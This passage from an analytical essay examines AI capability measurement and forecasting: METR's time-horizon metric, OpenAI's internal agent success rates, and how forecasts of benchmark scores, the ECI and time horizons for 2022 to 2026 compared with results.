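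The result depends heavily on the threshold. METR's curve can be fitted roughly to OpenAI's figures by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% figures are very rough, because both groups have success rates below 50% and the curve has to be extrapolated well beyond them, though October's figure does match Naam's. The 80% horizon hardly grew because success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve as in the invented example above. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's recent trend.

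The gap in levels is also smaller at 50%. If OpenAI's agents ran on models about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, 40 hours on METR's tasks corresponds to 2.2 hours on OpenAI's, a factor of 18. That matches the top of the range on METR's own code, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. An OpenAI researcher who knows the project might estimate two hours for a task that would take a newcomer a day or more. Naam acknowledges that METR and the forecasters expected such a gap, but puts the expected size at no more than tenfold.

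METR and OpenAI also grade different work. METR gives every model the same self-contained tasks and usually has a program score each attempt. OpenAI's figures cover whatever its staff asked the agents to do, and both the human time and whether the agent succeeded are estimates. An agent may fail at one of these requests because it was unclear or impossible. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can still contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

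Agents' success rate inside OpenAI also varies greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a fifth of all tasks shifted from monitoring to writing that code, the average success rate would fall by about 11 percentage points without any change in the agents. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate progress if staff now delegate harder work, but overstate it if staff have learned to avoid requests that agents tend to fail.

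So the internal data are good evidence that a 40-hour horizon isn't enough for a company to hand a week of its own research to a model. They are weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because the set of tasks isn't fixed and the series covers only seven months.

### When a long task is many short ones

The time horizon can also understate what agents can do in real work. Cotra notes that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, and have ported a very large game to another system. These projects would take a person weeks or months, and the results, though imperfect, were better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested.

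Cotra argues that the time horizon breaks down because very long tasks often divide into shorter ones. A month-long software project may contain no step that needs a month of continuous thought. If an agent can split up the project, do the parts separately and check each one, the time a human would need is no longer a good guide to the project's difficulty.

Suppose a project takes a person 160 hours and consists of 40 parts of 4 hours each. An agent with a 4-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing each part. If it gets only one attempt at each, it will almost certainly fail, because it has to succeed 40 times in a row. METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 gives it about a 4% chance on a 160-hour task. But if tests reveal whether each part works, and the agent can try each one up to ten times, it will finish the project about 96% of the time.

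The last figure assumes that every new attempt has a fresh 50% chance. But a model may fail every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, as METR found with GPT-5. If even one of the 40 parts is like that, retrying won't help. Cotra's examples also had unusually clear specifications, so an agent could tell when a part worked. Projects whose parts affect each other, or whose goals change, would benefit less.

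METR tries to avoid the issue by excluding work that people could easily split into independent pieces. This keeps the measure meaningful but makes it harder to extend. If most month-long software projects can be divided, METR has to search for ones that can't, and the horizon will be measured on increasingly unusual tasks. If METR includes divisible projects, the horizon could jump from days to months once agents learn to manage the parts. Cotra expected METR to struggle to find new software tasks of the original kind that could measure the best agents.

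It is also unclear what very long horizons mean. In its January note, METR asks whether an AI with a 3-year horizon could replace a person on a 3-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager, or would have to do the job entirely alone. METR's suite had no tasks that involved working with a person over many exchanges, so its results couldn't distinguish the two cases.

### The November 2026 suite

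METR's November update responds to several of these problems with longer tasks, but the full title of the report by Kinniment and colleagues includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal, the frontier horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

METR still rates tasks by human working time, but the times for the new long tasks are estimates. Using estimates solves the shortage of hard tasks but makes their lengths less certain. If METR's estimates are no better than they were in March, about one in five is wrong by more than a factor of four, so a task rated at 40 hours could take 10 hours or 160.

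The update includes a capability index, MCI, alongside the time horizon. If MCI infers task difficulty from the models' results, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, it avoids the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, but it can't estimate the difficulty of tasks that no model has solved.

METR also tested work that needs judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored them and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued that benchmarks overstate practical ability, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

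Judgment may improve more slowly than coding because companies can't train it the same way. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check the answer at once. A program can't do that for a choice of research direction, and it may take months to become clear whether the choice was good.

The evaluation-design task also brings back the problem at the bottom of the scale, because a score of zero is compatible with models producing several good evaluations in the next generation or none for years. Human working time doesn't help to predict when models will succeed either, because people could design an evaluation in a few days, which is well within the length of the software tasks that the best models can now complete.

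## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Few people have made numerical forecasts of benchmark scores, ECI values or time horizons for specific dates, and even fewer have checked them later. The best-known forecasts for 2022 were far too low, several for 2025 were too high, and those for 2026 were too low again. The errors therefore depend at least as much on the year as on the measure, which makes it hard to compare how predictable the measures are.

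### The 2022 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. On MMLU, the forecasters expected a score of 57.1% by June 30, 2022, and the result was 67.5%. On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, they expected the best score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by the same date, and it rose to 50.3%.

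The MATH result came from Minerva, a model that Google announced in the last days of the forecast period. If Google had announced it slightly later, the result would not have counted and the forecast error would have been smaller. Frontier scores rise in jumps, so the measured accuracy of a forecast for a single day depends partly on when models are released.

The MATH forecast was 38 percentage points too low. Converting that error to months of progress makes it comparable with errors in ECI points or hours, but the result depends on whether you use the pace the forecasters expected or the actual pace. The forecasters expected models to pass 50% only around mid-2025, so by their pace the result came about three years early. The best score actually rose from −2.60 to 0.01 in log-odds over ten and a half months, or about 0.25 a month. The forecast of 12.7% has log-odds of −1.93, which is 1.94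 too low, so at the actual pace the error was just under eight months.

Both figures are correct. The forecasters' schedule was off by three years, and the models would have passed 12.7% eight months before the deadline if they had improved steadily. When progress beats a forecast, the actual pace always gives a smaller error than the forecasted pace does, so a comparison between measures has to use the same kind of pace for each.

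### Forecasts from computing power

Another approach predicts scores from the computing power used in training rather than from dates. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI fitted curves to the scores of smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models with ten times the training compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Some tasks improved earlier than expected and others later, so much of the error cancelled out in the combined score.

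In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a model's score can go with a given amount of training compute. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve meant to lie above 98% of the open models at each level of compute. They divided the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against those from the next.

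On four of the benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a weaker result than predicting the scores themselves to within 2 points. If only 96% of the new models fall below the curve, twice as many are above it as intended, and the share doesn't measure how far above it they are. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The test also covered only amounts of compute that both periods had in common, so it didn't include predictions for models larger than those used to fit the curve.

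The clearest failure was on the hardest level of MATH, where too many new models beat the curve in the earliest test. The paper also covers about 2,400 more open models, including newer families such as Qwen3 and releases up to March 2026. According to the paper, the limit on math performance at a given amount of compute keeps rising, while some other tasks soon reach a stable ceiling set by model size. The math curve would therefore have gone out of date even if forecasters had known exactly how much compute future developers would use, which they also have to guess.

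### SWE-bench Verified in 2025

AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025, forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) checked this in August, soon after GPT-5 came out. The best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario was published to 75%, still short of the 85% forecast for the end of the month.

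There are several reasonable ways to turn this 10-point miss into months:

| Pace used for the conversion | Size of the miss |
|---|---|
| Percentage points, April to August 2025 | 3.6 months |
| Log-odds, April to August 2025 | 4.9 months |
| Percentage points, following six months | 10 months |
| Log-odds, following six months | 11 months |

With Vals AI's simple scaffold, the best models scored 82% in April 2026 and 97% by September, so they reached 85% roughly 8 to 12 months late. Developers' own setups usually score a few points higher and may have reached 85% sooner. Either way, the two estimates of the delay based on the pace before the deadline were too small, because progress slowed soon afterwards.

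Faulty items can make it meaningless to convert a forecast's error into months. If the flawed problems that led OpenAI to abandon the benchmark had capped scores at 83.6%, no model could ever have reached the forecast 85%.

Even on a benchmark with no faulty items, an error of a fixed number of points equals more and more time as scores approach 100%. The next table converts a 2-point error into time, using the pace of 0.24 log-odds a month from SWE-bench Verified's middle band.

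| Forecast | Result | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 10 days |
| 80% | 82% | 16 days |
| 90% | 92% | 1 month |
| 95% | 97% | 2.2 months |
| 97% | 99% | 4.7 months |
| 98% | 100% | Infinite |

Each of these errors equals ten items on a 500-item benchmark. Near the top of the scale, a few lucky answers or badly written tests can shift the error by months when it is converted into time. A forecaster with little skill can also achieve a small error in points by predicting 98% for any benchmark that is about to saturate.

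Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) faced the ceiling problem when they forecast RE-Bench scores in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027. RE-Bench is a set of machine learning research problems that METR also uses. It gives 0 for the starting code and 1 for a strong reference solution, and a better solution can score above 1. The best model had scored about 0.6. They defined saturation as 1.5 and fitted a logistic curve with an assumed upper limit of about 2, which put saturation in 2026. Moving the limit by 0.25 moved the date by about half a year.

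The final 80% ranges, which also allowed for other uncertainties, ran from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic and from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland. Lifland's range is so wide that it would be hard to call it wrong. METR's time-horizon results can't show whether either forecast was right, because METR turns each attempt at a RE-Bench problem into a pass or a fail.

### AI Digest's survey for the end of 2025

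AI Digest, a project of the forecasting organization Sage, asked people in late 2024 to predict AI progress by the end of 2025, including the best scores on five benchmarks. Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, submitted predictions on December 13 that were too high on almost every benchmark. The best model on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic ran, and the best SWE-bench Verified score was about 81%.

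The exception was FrontierMath, where Cotra's forecast was too low. The best score was around 2% on the day of the forecast. About a week later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored roughly 24%, and about 72% on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasting was much easier for anyone who filled in the survey after that announcement, so comparing forecasters requires knowing which day each one answered.

Cotra's largest miss was an underestimate of AI companies' revenue. The forecast for combined annualized revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about $17 billion, and the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. So the high benchmark forecasts didn't come from a general habit of expecting too much from AI.

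### Time-horizon forecasts from 2025

Lifland and Jurkovic also forecast the time horizon's doubling time, with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. They considered METR's long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, more robust than the recent trends of 3.5 months on METR's tasks and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, but they took the speed-up into account.

We can check these rates by using each to extend Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025 by 19 months, to September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. Faisal reports a time horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which the table treats as 40 hours. The table also converts each error into months, using METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months.

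| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon implied for September 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Slow end of the 80% range | 3.6 hours | 12 months too low |
| 207 days | METR's trend for 2019–2025 | 5.8 hours | 10 months too low |
| 4.5 months | Lifland and Jurkovic's median | 16 hours | 5 months too low |
| 109 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 33 hours | 1 month too low |
| 2.5 months | Fast end of the 80% range | 160 hours | 7 months too high |

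The result lies inside the range, but a range from half a working day to a month of work is too wide to help much with planning. The trend with the most data did poorly, and the one based on a handful of recent models came closest. This favours using recent data, but not as a general rule, because the 2.5-month trend from SWE-bench Verified was also recent and would have been far too fast.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40–45% chance that growth would be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this gives a time horizon of about 31 hours for September 2026, which is also close.

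A steeper line on one of AI 2027's charts did much worse. According to another commenter in the thread by tdo, it showed the 80% time horizon reaching 4 hours by the end of 2025. The commenter took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August as strong evidence against the line. In December, The Decoder reported 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was 3.2 doublings short of 4 hours, or about 14 months behind the line at 4.5 months per doubling. The model's 50% horizon was nearly 5 hours, so the forecast would have looked good to anyone who overlooked that it was for 80% success.

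People still disagree about whether progress in the AI 2027 scenario was too fast or too slow. In December 2025, one of its writers thought that actual progress had been somewhat slower than the scenario. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that progress was several months ahead of the scenario, based on METR's findings on AI research inside Anthropic. The same month, Naam argued that the scenario overstates real-world ability by a factor of more than 100, and that the gap had roughly tripled since June.

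These judgements concern different things. Naam's factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, or about two years at 3.6 months per doubling. But it comes from comparing a forecast about METR-style tasks with AI companies' internal work, so it doesn't measure how well anyone predicted METR's results.

### One forecaster, three measures

Cotra's forecasts for December 31, 2026, provide the fairest comparison so far because one person forecast all three kinds of measure on the same day, January 14.

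Cotra's median forecast for the 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at the time. Cotra also forecast a top ECI score of 169, when the top score was 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year. Cotra estimated that an ECI of 169 would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, but forecast about 80% in the expectation that progress would slow near the top.

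| Measure | Forecast for end of 2026 | Result so far | When models reached the forecast level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | About 80% | 87% (Claude Fable 5) | At least 6 months early |
| ECI | 169 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 2 to 4 months early |
| 50% time horizon | 24 hours (15 to 40) | About 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | At least 3 months early |

All three forecasts were too low. The date for the ECI depends on which of GPT-6 Astra's two published scores, 169 or 166, is right. The record of 174 is probably not a fluke of one model, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same.

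The FrontierMath forecast looks the furthest off, but part of the gain in scores may have come from Epoch AI's repair of the benchmark in June. Claude Fable 5 also scored 87% with an ECI of only 162.5, whereas the January estimate linked a score of 85% to an ECI of 169. Either the repaired benchmark is easier, or models improved faster in mathematics than in general.

The errors in the ECI and the time horizon can be converted with these formulas:

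Error in months (ECI) = 12 × (result − forecast) / points gained per year

Error in months (time horizon) = doubling time × log₂(result / forecast)

The actual time horizon was 1.67 times the forecast (40/24), a difference of 0.74 doublings, or about 2.7 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. The ECI forecast was 5 points too low, which is 4.3 months of progress at Epoch AI's long-run rate of 14 points a year. It is 3.7 months at the rate of 16.4 points a year that OpenAI has measured since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

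The time horizon and ECI forecasts were off by almost the same amount of time if both errors are converted at a recent pace. The figures above make the time horizon look better forecast by a month or more, but they use a recent, fast pace for the time horizon (doubling every 3.6 months) and a two-year average for the ECI (14 points a year). The top ECI rose by 20 points in the year between Gemini 3 Pro, which held the record in January, and Claude Fable 5.2. At that pace, the 5-point ECI error is 3 months.

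These errors would grow if progress continued until the end of the year, the date the forecasts were for. METR published its reading nearly six weeks earlier, on November 20. At the same pace, the horizon would rise from 40 to about 52 hours by the end of the year, and the January forecast would be too low by 4 months of progress.

The measured time horizon is much less certain than this arithmetic suggests, because it relies mostly on estimates of how long the tasks take humans. If the true horizon were 20 hours, Cotra's forecast of 24 hours would have been slightly too high. If it were 80 hours, the forecast would have been too low by more than 6 months of progress. Fithian found that difficulty is flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, which doesn't affect this conversion from hours to months but would distort one for much shorter horizons.

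In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, so more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year had already happened. On March 5, Cotra revised the forecast, writing that the horizon would probably exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

That revision now looks too high. A horizon of 40 hours is 1.3 doublings below 100, or almost 5 months of progress at the November pace. If the horizon reaches the projected 52 hours at the end of the year, the revision will still be more than 3 months too high, which is about as far off as the original forecast was too low. A forecast of 49 hours, halfway between the two in doublings, would have been close. Cotra had good reasons to revise, but the new forecast relied heavily on one estimate with a very wide margin of error.

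### Are time horizons easier to forecast?

In the only like-for-like comparison, the forecasts for time horizons and the ECI had about equal errors, and choosing a different pace reverses which error is larger. The record therefore doesn't show that time horizons are easier to forecast. Both forecasts did better than the one for FrontierMath, which fits the argument against raw scores, but FrontierMath is a single benchmark and its developers changed the items that year.

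The three low forecasts of 2026 are also closer to one mistake than to three independent ones, because faster progress raises mathematics scores, the ECI and time horizons together. Forecasters in general didn't expect progress to speed up as much as it did. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before. METR estimated that it was about 1.9 times as fast.

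METR's changes to its task suite also make forecasts harder to judge. When METR enlarged the suite in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured, and the new horizons mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. Yet the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which raises the number of doublings in a year from 2.2 to 2.8. The choice of suite could therefore change a one-year forecast by about 0.6 doublings, nearly as much as Cotra's error of 0.74.

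Pimpale and colleagues provide better evidence for pooled measures. In their backtest, the error fell by about a third when they estimated general capability first. This supports indices like the ECI over raw scores, but they didn't test whether time horizons are easier to predict than either.

The time horizon does have one practical advantage, which is that a forecast can still be checked after the tasks used to make it become too easy. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, and METR calls its January suite unreliable above 16 hours. METR could still roughly check the forecast by building longer tasks and measuring them in the same unit. A forecast of the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2026 could hardly have been tested, because the best score had reached 97% by September, and forecasters who expected slow progress from there would have given almost the same number as those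 who expected very fast progress.
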